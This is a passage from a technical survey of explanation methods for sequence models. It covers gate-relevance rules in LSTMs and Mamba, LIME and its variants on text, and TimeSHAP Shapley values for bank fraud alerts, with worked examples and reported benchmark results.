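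GRUs follow this update exactly. For LSTMs, Du and colleagues use $\alpha_t = f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$, which omits the $\tanh$ between the cell state and the hidden state. The formula closely resembles the one for signal-takes-all and has the same limitation, that a word gets no credit for erasing what came before. It also credits the current word with everything its step adds, even when the addition depends on earlier words.

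Du and colleagues tested REAT on 142 film-review texts, each with two parts joined by "but". They deleted the part with the higher score and measured the drop in the probability of the target class. With an LSTM, the average drop was 0.318 for REAT, 0.253 for integrated gradients and 0.199 for gradient times input. With a GRU, REAT's lead over gradient times input was small, 0.311 against 0.301. They did not compare REAT with relevance propagation or contextual decomposition, so the test doesn't show which of the three is best.

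Du and colleagues also used REAT to investigate a mistake. An LSTM was 99.97% confident that a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" was negative, and REAT gave "terribly" the highest score. They suspected that the network treated the word as a form of "terrible", so they collected the scores of both words and found that both consistently counted against a positive rating. This is stronger evidence than the single heatmap, although the scores still came from the same method.

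### What subtraction reveals

Arras and colleagues computed the correlation between the scores and each of the two input numbers. They also measured how much of the total relevance, ignoring signs, fell on the two correct positions. The table shows averages over the 50 networks for each task. On subtraction, the correlations should be 1 for $n_a$ and −1 for $n_b$.

| Method | Addition: share on correct positions | Subtraction: share on correct positions | Subtraction: correlation with $n_a$ | Subtraction: correlation with $n_b$ |
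|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.979 | −0.988 |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | 0.990 | −0.690 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | −0.259 | −0.500 |
| Propagation, signal-takes-all | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.985 | −0.993 |
| Propagation, proportional | 18.1% | 15.0% | 0.031 | −0.084 |
| Propagation, absolute | 18.0% | 15.1% | 0.012 | −0.230 |
| Propagation, half each | 54.1% | 42.3% | 0.077 | −0.289 |

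Spreading relevance evenly over 13 or 14 elements would put about 15% of it on the two correct ones. The proportional and absolute rules do no better than that on subtraction. These two rules and the half-each rule fail even on addition, where the other four methods are almost perfect.

Addition is easy to explain because each number changes the total by its own value, regardless of its position or the other numbers in the sequence. In subtraction, the same number is added if it comes first and subtracted if it comes second. The single cell has to track whether a number has already arrived and treat the next one differently, which Arras and colleagues say requires the gates. An explanation method that assumes the elements act independently can therefore pass the addition test but fail the subtraction test.

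For occlusion, they blame out-of-distribution inputs. In training, the networks always saw two marked numbers, so they never learned an answer for a sequence with one of them blanked. That doesn't directly explain why three quarters of the relevance landed on distractors, but blanking a distractor also creates an unfamiliar element, with zeros in both slots. In the addition task, the numbers run from −1 to 1, so zero is in the middle of their range. In the subtraction task, they are all between 0.5 and 1, so a blank is further from anything the network has seen. This may be why blanking did so little harm in addition.

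For contextual decomposition, the suggested cause is saturation. When a gate is almost fully open or closed, dividing its value into additive parts can be very inaccurate. The method's rule for interactions probably makes this worse, since in subtraction the effect of one number depends on the other. The results also varied widely across the 50 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for the correlation with $n_a$.

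Gradient times input also passes the arithmetic test, but less impressively, because the task is linear. If a network computes $n_a - n_b$ near the given input, the derivatives are 1 for $n_a$, −1 for $n_b$ and 0 for the distractors. Multiplying them by the inputs gives the correct scores, however the network computes the difference. On film reviews, where the output is far from linear, the same method scored only 66 on the deletion test. Arras and colleagues rightly treat their arithmetic test as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a method will work on a harder task.

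The film review results support using signal-takes-all. With this rule, relevance propagation scored 97 on correctly classified sentences, compared with only 15, −1 and −3 for the proportional, absolute and half-each rules. Contextual decomposition scored 92 on the same sentences despite failing at subtraction, perhaps because a few strong words determine the sentiment of many reviews regardless of word order. On misclassified sentences, signal-takes-all scored 49 and contextual decomposition scored 36.

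### When the gate decides

Signal-takes-all works well in these tests, but the argument for giving gates no relevance is incomplete, because the forward pass accounts for how far a gate was open but not for which input opened it.

The rule can still pick up some effects of context. Arras and colleagues averaged its scores for the class "negative" over 213 two-word phrases in which a negation preceded a positive word and which the network correctly classified as "negative". The negation scored 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. In the heatmaps from 2017, "not" counted towards "very negative" before a word such as "funny" and against it before "horrible". The rule can detect these effects because it cuts off only the influence that passes through the gates. New content depends on the hidden state as well as on the current word, so relevance can still pass back through the hidden state.

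In their chapter with Hochreiter, Arras and colleagues report a case in which that influence was essential. In a simple game, an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which earn a reward only if it has already picked up a moneybag. The agent receives the whole reward at the end. An LSTM learned to predict this reward from the sequence of moves and events, and the researchers used relevance propagation to trace the reward back to individual events.

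The network had learned to count coins in a memory cell whose input gate opened once the agent had the moneybag. Signal-takes-all gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, even though the agent could get no reward without the moneybag. The proportional and half-each rules detected the moneybag and the moves that led to it. These results come from example sequences, and the researchers had simplified the LSTM by removing its forget and output gates and making all new content positive. The last change matters because two positive factors can't cancel in the proportional rule's denominator, as 0.9 and −0.8 nearly did above.

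Standard LSTMs have the same problem to some degree. Arras and colleagues found that signal-takes-all did worse on the arithmetic tasks when they gave the network more memory cells. They suggest that larger networks may also use the gates to store the numbers. The rule scored 99.3% on networks with a single memory cell, which leaves little room for this, so it may not do as well on an LSTM with hundreds of cells.

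### From LSTMs to Mamba

The same question arises in state-space models such as Mamba, because their input-dependent matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ act much like gates. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from gradient times input, found three places in the network where it failed to conserve relevance, and devised a rule for each.

One is Mamba's activation function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, where they treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant. Another is the recurrent step, where they treat $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, which is equivalent to signal-takes-all. The last is an output gate, which multiplies the result of the recurrent step by another function of the same input. Both factors depend on the input, so gradient times input counts the product twice, and they correct this by giving each factor half the relevance. With these changes, an explanation takes one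 forward and one backward pass.

MambaLRP was tested by deleting words in order of relevance. The score is the difference between the effect of deleting the least relevant words first and the effect of deleting the most relevant words first. For a Mamba model with 130 million parameters on film reviews, MambaLRP scored 1.978, integrated gradients 0.857 and plain gradient times input 0.078. Removing the rule for the recurrent step lowered MambaLRP's score the most, to 0.577.

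At Mamba's output gate, however, splitting relevance equally between the gate and the signal it multiplies scored better than giving the gate none, by 1.978 to 1.577 on film reviews and by 4.715 to 3.592 on images. The reverse held for LSTMs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that the equal split stays closer to the direction of the gradient. Mamba's output gate is also less like a gate than its name suggests, because its values are not limited to between 0 and 1 and can carry content of their own. The right rule seems to depend on what a factor does in the network, so a rule that works for one architecture needs testing again on another.

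MambaLRP still gives a word no credit for changing $A_t$ and so erasing what came before. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, addressed this for VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture as four sequences. Their method compares the network's values on the actual image with those on a reference image, which plays the part of a baseline input. If a product $ab$ had the values $a^0$ and $b^0$ on the reference, and the factors changed by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, the shares are

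$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac12 \Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac12 \Delta a\,\Delta b .$$

Each factor gets the effect of its own change plus half of the joint effect. In the earlier example, suppose the reference values were 0.5 for the gate and 0 for the signal. The gate of 0.9 then gets −0.16 and the signal of −0.8 gets −0.56. A gate that stayed at its reference value would get nothing, which seems fairer than always giving the gate half or always giving it nothing. In the three-factor product that writes new content to Mamba's memory, each pair shares its joint effect equally and all three share what remains.

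Kakati and Puhan tested two sizes of VMamba on 1,000 images by replacing pixels in order of relevance. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 against MambaLRP's 3.88 on the smaller model, and 3.81 against 3.72 on the larger. When they used blurred pixels, the advantage nearly disappeared. Even the faster version of MambaLIFT took 3.2 seconds per image on the smaller model, compared with 0.06 for MambaLRP. The gains are modest for the extra computing time, and the experiments do not show whether they would hold for text.

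The choice of reference had a much larger effect. Changing the reference from the average colour to black barely changed the total to explain, which stayed at about 8.9, but the two heatmaps had a rank correlation of only 0.11. Both heatmaps conserved relevance exactly.

Kakati and Puhan also checked whether the gates' shares of relevance predicted their effects. In one block of the network at a time, they reset $B_t$, $C_t$ and the step size that controls $A_t$ to their reference values, and measured how far the class score fell. The rank correlation between this fall and the relevance assigned to those factors was between −0.12 and −0.01, depending on the reference. For the content entering the memory, it was between 0.29 and 0.39. A gate's share of relevance is therefore a poor guide to how changing the gate would affect the output. Someone who needs to know that effect can reset the gate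 and run the network again.

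## Newsgroup posts and verb agreement: LIME for word sequences

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) only requires running the network on new inputs, whereas relevance propagation requires access to the network's weights and a suitable rule for each of its operations. LIME creates many altered versions of one input, records the network's output for each and fits a surrogate model to those outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

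### Fitting a weighted sum to one text

LIME represents a text with $d$ distinct words as a row of $d$ ones. Changing a one to a zero removes every occurrence of that word. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software does with its default settings:

1. Draw a random number of words to remove, from one to all $d$, and then draw that many words at random. Repeat this 5,000 times.
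2. Run the model on each shortened text and record the probability of the class in question.
3. Give each shortened text a weight that falls as the number of missing words rises.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the words to the recorded probabilities, so that errors on texts with high weights count most.

The coefficients of the weighted sum are the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as one minimisation:

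$$\xi(\mathbf{x}) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \big(f(\mathbf{z}_i) - g(z'_i)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ is a shortened text, $z'_i$ is its row of zeros and ones, $\pi_i$ is its weight and $f$ is the network's probability. The surrogate $g$ comes from a family $G$ of simple models, here weighted sums. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. For text, it is infinite if more than $K$ words have nonzero coefficients, which limits the explanation to $K$ words. Solving the problem exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select $K$ words with the Lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those words by least squares.

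The weight depends only on the share $t$ of distinct words that are missing:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how wide a neighbourhood of the original text counts as local. At the default of 0.25, a sample gets a weight of 0.87 if a quarter of the original words are missing, 0.50 if half are and 0.14 if three quarters are. About half of the samples lack at least half of the words, so "local" covers texts that differ a great deal from the original.

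Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to use at most ten words in any product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged.

LIME also exposed a bad classifier. A support vector machine distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Removing many such words and retraining raised it to 69.0%. This improvement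 is much better evidence for the explanation than the explanation's plausibility.

None of these classifiers used word order, however, and a recurrent network does.

### What happens to "not good"

Suppose a network gives the following outputs for "not good" and its three shortened versions. The last column shows the best weighted sum when all four texts have equal weight.

| Text | Network | Surrogate |
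|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.4 |
| not | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| good | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| not good | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The fit gives "not" a score of −1.0 and "good" a score of 0.2, with a constant of 0.4. Its predictions are each off by 0.4. Taking more samples can't help, because the fit already includes every possible version.

On its own, "good" raises the output by 1.0, but after "not" it lowers the output by 0.6. A weighted sum has only one weight for "good", which here is the average, 0.2. An extra term of −1.6 for texts that contain both words would make the fit exact, but a text of 100 distinct words has 4,950 word pairs. Knab and colleagues list a variant, QLIME, that fits a quadratic surrogate. They also list Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, which returns rules and could identify "not bad" as a sign of a positive review.

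The scores also depend on the choice of weights. If the empty text gets almost no weight, because it is furthest from the original, the scores become −1.8 for "not" and −0.6 for "good", the same as the occlusion scores. The score for "good" is therefore positive in a wide neighbourhood and negative in a narrow one.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the input. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the result to the user. In the equal-weight example, the surrogate accounts for 62% of the variance in the outputs, so a reader shown this figure would at least have reason to doubt the 0.2.

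### Keeping words in order

Removing words at random also breaks up sentences. For example, removing "a" and "good" from "not a good film" leaves "not film", which is probably out of distribution for an LSTM. Poerner and colleagues therefore adapted LIME to sample fragments of consecutive words. They called the result LIMSSE, where SS stands for "substring".

LIMSSE draws a length from one to six words and a starting position, runs the network on the resulting fragment alone, and repeats this 3,000 times. Each position in the text gets its own coefficient, so two occurrences of the same word can have different scores, which LIME does not allow.

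Poerner and colleagues tried three ways of fitting the coefficients $v$. Two of them minimise squared error,

$$\sum_n \big(z_n^\top v - o(\mathbf{Z}_n)\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{Z}_n$ is a fragment, $z_n$ marks the positions it covers, and $o$ is either the class score or the class probability. The other needs only the network's decision. It sets $y_n$ to 1 if the network assigns the fragment to the target class and to 0 otherwise, and minimises

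$$-\sum_n \Big[y_n \log \sigma(z_n^\top v) + (1-y_n)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_n^\top v)\big)\Big].$$

This version works with a system that reveals nothing but its verdict, but it ignores how strong the evidence in a fragment is.

LIMSSE has no proximity weights, and a six-word fragment is very different from a 200-word post, so the surrogate describes how the network treats short pieces of the post rather than the whole post. However, there are far fewer fragments to sample than ways to remove words. A 200-word post allows $2^{200}$ choices of which words to remove, but a text of $T$ words has only $6T-15$ fragments of up to six words. That is 1,185 fragments for the same post, so 3,000 samples cover most of them.

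### Ten sentences from different posts

To test attributions without human annotators, Poerner and colleagues shuffled the sentences of newsgroup posts and joined them ten at a time. If a network assigns a hybrid document to the group on Middle Eastern politics, the evidence should be in a sentence from that group. A method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest is in such a sentence. The researchers discarded the 14% to 20% of hybrids that a network assigned to a group none of the sentences came from, which left about 3,000 for each network.

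With a bidirectional LSTM, LIMSSE scored a hit on 83% of the hybrids when it used class scores or probabilities, and 78% when it used only decisions. Relevance propagation, with the signal-takes-all rule for gates, reached 79%. The gradient norm scored 25%, barely better than the 22% for a random word. A version of LIMSSE had the best result on each of the five types of network that Poerner and colleagues trained on the newsgroups.

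The task suits LIMSSE because a few words are often enough to identify a newsgroup, and a short fragment can contain them. It is harder for occlusion because a document usually has several clues to its topic. Blanking one word at a time gave 60%, while blanking seven consecutive words and averaging the effects gave 74%.

The test also assumes that the network's evidence for a topic comes from posts on that topic, which can be false. A post about the Middle East may contain an unrelated sentence, and the network may rely on a stray name in a post from another group. A faithful method would then lose a point for correctly identifying the word the network used. Poerner and colleagues accept that the accuracies are imprecise in absolute terms, but argue that they are still useful for comparing methods. That seems fair for a gap as large as 83% against 25%, but is less convincing for the 4-point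 gap between LIMSSE and relevance propagation.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Poerner and colleagues' other test depends on the structure of a whole sentence. An LSTM reads a sentence from Wikipedia up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Earlier work had shown that such a network can be right more than 99% of the time. Since the subject determines the verb's number, the word that an explanation ranks highest should be the subject whenever the network is right. There were about 1.4 million such sentences.

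| Method | Hybrid documents: right sentence | Verb agreement: subject |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, class score | 83% | 67% |
| LIMSSE, decision only | 78% | 44% |
| Relevance propagation | 79% | 86% |
| Occlusion, one word | 60% | 86% |
| Occlusion, seven words | 74% | 63% |
| Gradient times input | 59% | 73% |
| Gradient norm | 25% | 63% |
| Last word before the verb | – | 66% |
| Random word | 22% | 27% |

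LIMSSE found the subject 67% of the time, which is hardly better than always choosing the last word before the verb. Poerner and colleagues say this is because LIMSSE can't detect a dependency longer than the fragments it samples. In one of their examples, the subject "information" is separated from the verb "is" by thirteen words, including several singular nouns such as "return" and "religion". No fragment of six words contains both the subject and the verb. The network treats each fragment as the start of a new sentence, so "the christian religion" suggests a singular verb even though "religion" is not the subject of the original sentence.

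LIMSSE therefore picks out singular nouns wherever they appear in the sentence. The results support this, since LIMSSE's top word was a noun of the right number in 82% of the sentences and the subject itself in 67%. Longer fragments might help, but the problem with "not good" would remain. Whether "religion" affects the verb depends on whether another noun is already the subject, which a weighted sum can't express.

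Blanking one word, which leaves the rest of the sentence in place, did as well here as relevance propagation. Blanking seven words did worse than choosing the last word, although it had been the better form of occlusion on the hybrid documents. The right number of words to blank depends on how the network uses the text, which is often what the user wants to find out.

The subject is also not always the only clue to the verb's number. In a sentence that begins "few if any events in history", the word "few" is good evidence for a plural verb, but a method that ranks it first gets no credit. In the roughly 20,000 sentences where a network predicted the wrong number, the subject can't serve as the right answer, so Poerner and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked word was a noun with the number the network had predicted. For the LSTM, LIMSSE scored 55% and relevance propagation 52%. The large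 gap between them had narrowed to three percentage points on the mistakes, which are often the decisions that most need explaining. However, this test is weaker because a mistake need not come from a noun.

### What LIME's scores converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, and derived a formula for them. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give a simpler form for a wide neighbourhood:

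$$\beta_j = 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ kept}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ kept}]\right)$$

The first term is the model's average output over the shortened texts that keep word $j$. The formula subtracts the same average for a typical word, then multiplies the difference by 3 to correct for the way LIME samples. Suppose a model returns 1 if "food" is present and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 over the shortened texts that keep "food". If the original text is long, the average is 2/3 over those that keep some other given word, because texts that keep one word have usually lost few of the others. The difference is 1/3, so "food" gets a score of 1.

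If a model returns 1 only when two particular words are both present, LIME gives each about 0.5. If the model requires three, each gets 0.3. Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of the explanations, so these results can be combined. One of their examples is a decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a long review, the formula gives 0.7 to "food", 0.2 to each of the other two words and almost nothing to the rest.

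The same rule applies to "not good". Suppose the four outputs in the earlier table hold in a long review whose other words have no effect. "Good" contributes 1.0 on its own and gets half of the −1.6 for the pair, so its score is 0.2. The score for "not" is −1.0. Both scores are the same as in the two-word text.

For a linear model of word frequencies, LIME's score for a word is approximately 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient and its value in the text. Apart from the constant, this is gradient times input. Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME gives high scores to the words that matter in linear models and simple decision trees, which is reassuring, but they did not obtain such results for recurrent networks.

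Their guarantee is also very weak for small neighbourhoods. The number of samples it requires grows with $d^9$ and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is $e^{160}$ at the default bandwidth. That many samples are sufficient to guarantee the result, but LIME needs fewer in practice. In 100 runs with default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, the scores were close to the theoretical values.

Changing the bandwidth can change the sign of a word's score. In one experiment, the score for "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

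LIME's scores also depend on what replaces a removed word. Lopardo and colleagues analysed a small attention-based classifier for which LIME substitutes an "unknown word" token. They showed that a word's score depends on the difference between its contribution and that of the token in the same place. A word that affects the classifier about as much as the token does gets a score near zero, even if both effects are large. LIME therefore has a baseline input, as integrated gradients does, and the user has to choose it just as carefully.

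### Different runs, different words

Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to noise from random sampling, because distant samples get low weights. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (*S-LIME*, 2021) tested this on an LSTM that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. The network read 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, which LIME treated as 600 separate features. They ran LIME 20 times for each of two patients, with 1,000 samples per run. Pairs of runs agreed on the most important feature only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for the other. The average overlap between their top-five lists (shared features divided by all features on either list) was 0.26 and 0.18, where sharing two of five features gives 0.25.

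A thousand samples is not many for 600 features, so these figures probably overstate the problem for short texts. But the default of 5,000 isn't always enough. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, varied the number of samples between 1,000 and 7,000 for three transformers and compared the explanations with those from the default. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two datasets, and 71.5% on film reviews. Explanations were less stable for longer documents. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) reports that explanations of pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens also changed from run to run with 5,000 samples. Repeatable results took about 50,000 samples and several minutes per report.

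Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to let the data determine the number of samples. Their version of the Lasso adds features one at a time, choosing whichever correlates best with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the correlations of the two leading candidates. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat s^2}{n}},$$

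where $\hat s^2/n$ is the estimated variance of the difference and $Z_\alpha$ sets the required confidence. The factor of 2 is there because a repeat run would have its own sampling noise. If the lead is too small, S-LIME estimates how many samples would settle the matter, draws them and starts again. With a limit of 100,000 samples, all 20 runs agreed on the top feature for both patients. The overlap of the top five rose to 1.0 and 0.78.

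However, scores can be repeatable without being faithful. The fit to "not good" uses every possible sample, so it has no random error, but it is still wrong about every text. Zhou and colleagues warn that a weighted sum of a few features may not approximate a recurrent network well.

Narrowing the neighbourhood should improve the approximation, but *OptiLIME* (2020) found that it also makes the scores less stable. If the neighbourhood is very narrow, nearly all the samples have negligible weights. *GLIME* (2023) shows that the penalty on large coefficients, which the standard software includes in its fit, then dominates and that the scores converge slowly. It proposes drawing more samples close to the original input, instead of drawing them from everywhere and then discounting most of them.

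Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found that a very narrow neighbourhood could reduce every score to zero. Their method, also named *S-LIME*, partly fades features instead of removing them, and its scores approach the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. This works for time series and images, but Gaudel and colleagues rule it out for text because a word is either present or absent. Someone with access to a network's word vectors could scale those, as integrated gradients does, but would no longer be treating the network as a black box.

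Knab and colleagues' survey covers nearly fifty variants of LIME, only two of them specifically for text. Half of the variants have no public code, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to tell which works best. *Green LIME* (2025) replaces random sampling with a planned set of inputs, an approach from the statistical design of experiments.

LIME beat occlusion in the November 2026 deletion test on a small language model, but *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found it unstable on records of business processes, which are sequences of events. The classifiers in that study were not recurrent. The researchers measured the stability of LIME's explanations on each dataset with two classifiers. The rank correlation between the two sets of stability measurements was about 0.43, compared with 0.88 for their own method. A user who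 finds LIME stable with one model should therefore check again after switching to another, even on the same data.

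## Bank fraud alerts: Shapley values for events

A bank account's history is a sequence of events, such as logins, payments and password changes. In account takeover fraud, someone gains access to another person's account and makes payments from it. An analyst who receives an alert about a payment needs to know which events in the history led to the alert.

In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) studied fraud alerts at Feedzai, a company that builds fraud detection systems. Their data held about 20 million events. Roughly 70% were logins, 20% were transactions and 10% were enrolments, which are changes to account settings such as a new password or device. A GRU-based network reads the event history and scores each transaction for fraud. On test data it caught 79.9% of the fraud, with a false positive rate of 0.89%. They explained its alerts using Shapley values, a rule from game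 theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

### Three events and one alert

Suppose a network assigns a fraud score of 0.90 to a history of three events, A, B and C. The table shows the network's score when neutral stand-ins replace some of the events.

| Events present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

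Together, the events raise the score by 0.85, but how much each one adds depends on the order in which they arrive. In the order A, B, C, A adds 0.05, B adds 0.10 and C adds 0.70. In the order C, B, A, C adds 0.10, B adds 0.25 and A adds 0.50.

An event's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ events and $v(S)$ the score when only the events in $S$ are present. Then

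$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the events in $S$ come before event $i$. For A, the six orders give 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.50, which average 0.225. The values for B and C are 0.275 and 0.35, and the three add up to 0.85.

As Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) explain in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, the Shapley value is the only rule that has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total, which is called completeness. Two events that always add the same amount get equal shares. An event that never changes the score gets a share of zero. If a model is the sum of two others, each event's share is the sum of its shares in those two models.

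Despite their fair-sounding properties, Shapley values don't preserve the most important fact about this alert, which is that combinations of events account for 0.65 of the 0.85 increase in the score. On their own, events A, B and C raise the score by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, or 0.20 in total. The pairs add 0.05 for A and B, 0.10 for A and C, and 0.20 for B and C. The last 0.30 appears only when all three events are present. The Shapley value splits each combination's effect equally among its members, so A's share is 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.225.

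A second network that starts at 0.05 and simply adds 0.225 for A, 0.275 for B and 0.35 for C has the same Shapley values. If the bank raises an alert at 0.5, removing any one event cancels the alert in the first network but not in the second. An analyst who sees only the three Shapley values can't tell which network produced them.

Interaction values address this by adding scores for pairs and larger groups, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes, but they make the explanation much longer. The problem is common in practice. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, labelled each feature in a prediction by its role, such as acting alone, needing other features or duplicating them. In eight tabular datasets, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley scores had different labels.

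### Shapley values from a regression

The number of subsets doubles with every event, so the formula soon becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a regression like LIME's also gives Shapley values if it weights the subsets correctly. Their method, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum to the network's scores and gives each subset the weight

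$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate must match the network exactly on both. LIME's weights fall as more elements go missing, whereas KernelSHAP's are highest for the smallest and largest subsets. With ten events, a subset of one or nine events gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. For a long sequence, KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of subsets.

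With three events, all six partial subsets get a weight of 1/3. The best-fitting surrogate that returns 0.05 for no events and 0.90 for all three is the second network from the example above, with coefficients of 0.225, 0.275 and 0.35. These are exactly the Shapley values, even though the surrogate fits the real network badly. For B and C without A it predicts 0.675, but the real network's score is 0.40, and its predictions for the other five partial subsets are also too high.

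### Events, features and cells

Standard KernelSHAP explains a single input vector. When applied to the latest event with the hidden state left unchanged, it assigns all the credit to that event. TimeSHAP instead changes the whole sequence and reruns the network, which requires no access to the weights.

The history forms a grid with one column per event and one row per feature, such as the amount or the location. TimeSHAP scores events by replacing whole columns with average values from the training data. It scores features by replacing whole rows in the same way, which removes a feature from every event at once.

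Scoring single cells is harder because a history of 60 events with 10 features each has 600 cells. TimeSHAP first finds the events and features with high scores, then scores separately only the cells where they cross. It groups the remaining cells of each important event, the remaining cells of each important feature, and everything else. With two important events and three important features, this leaves 13 groups. Bento and colleagues assume that the important cells lie at these crossings, but the method could miss a cell if other cells in the same event or feature cancel its effect.

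### Grouping the old events

In a sample of 1,000 alerts, the median history had about 139 events, and so roughly $2^{139}$ subsets of events. TimeSHAP evaluates at most 32,000 subsets, enough to cover every subset of about 15 events. It therefore treats the older part of the history as a single event.

To find the cut, it splits the history into an old part $O$ and a recent part $Q$ and computes the old part's Shapley value from four runs of the network:

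$$R_O = \tfrac12\big[v(O) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(O \cup Q) - v(Q)\big].$$

It starts with only the latest event in the recent part and moves the cut back in time until $R_O$ is within a tolerance of zero. At the chosen tolerance of 0.025, the median length fell to 14 events, and 58% of the histories became short enough to compute exact Shapley values, up from 10%. Across ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 times their mean to 0.98 times, which is still large.

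The grouping assumes that the network's memory fades, so that one cut can separate recent events that matter from older ones that don't. Bento and colleagues cite earlier evidence that recurrent networks seldom retain information from the distant past. They also test the assumption on each history, and the second term of the formula captures old events that change the effect of recent ones.

However, the test measures only the total effect of the older events. Suppose an old login from abroad raises the score by 0.3 and a later security check lowers it by 0.3. Their effects add up to zero, so the method could group both events and hide their individual effects. The memory also doesn't always fade quickly, since one history still had 1,130 events after grouping.

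### What the fraud network used

On average, the latest transaction contributed 41% of an alert's score and earlier events contributed 59%. In one alert with a score of 0.84, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001. An enrolment four events earlier contributed 0.48, the login after it 0.049, and the next two transactions 0.089 and 0.24. This is a pattern fraud analysts know well, in which a thief changes the account settings, logs in and moves the money.

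Bento and colleagues conclude that the earlier events were enough for the network to recognise a stolen account. The current transaction's score of 0.001 supports this. A Shapley value also counts an event's effect when other events are missing, so the transaction added little even then, unless positive and negative effects cancelled out. But the separate scores don't show whether the network needed the full sequence of enrolment, login and transaction, or would have reacted to the enrolment alone. Testing the network with different combinations of these events removed would show which.

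In the feature scores, the client's age contributed 0.090 on average, about as much as the type of event, which suggested that the network might treat older clients differently. Evidence about its general behaviour came from a later audit, which found a disparity in false positive rates for older clients.

### Removing an event that others depend on

All these values depend on what replaces a missing event. Events on an account depend on one another, so replacing a login but keeping the payment that followed it can create an out-of-distribution input.

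There are two main ways to define the score for a partial history. The marginal version draws the missing values from the training data without regard to the values that remain. The conditional version draws them from histories consistent with those values:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{x}_S, \mathbf{X}_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{X}) \mid \mathbf{X}_S = \mathbf{x}_S\big].$$

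Here $\mathbf{x}_S$ holds the values that remain, $\mathbf{X}$ is a random history and $\bar S$ is the missing part. Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional and marginal versions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined their values with the conditional version but approximated it by assuming independence. Filling in a single average, as TimeSHAP does, matches the marginal version only if the model is also linear.

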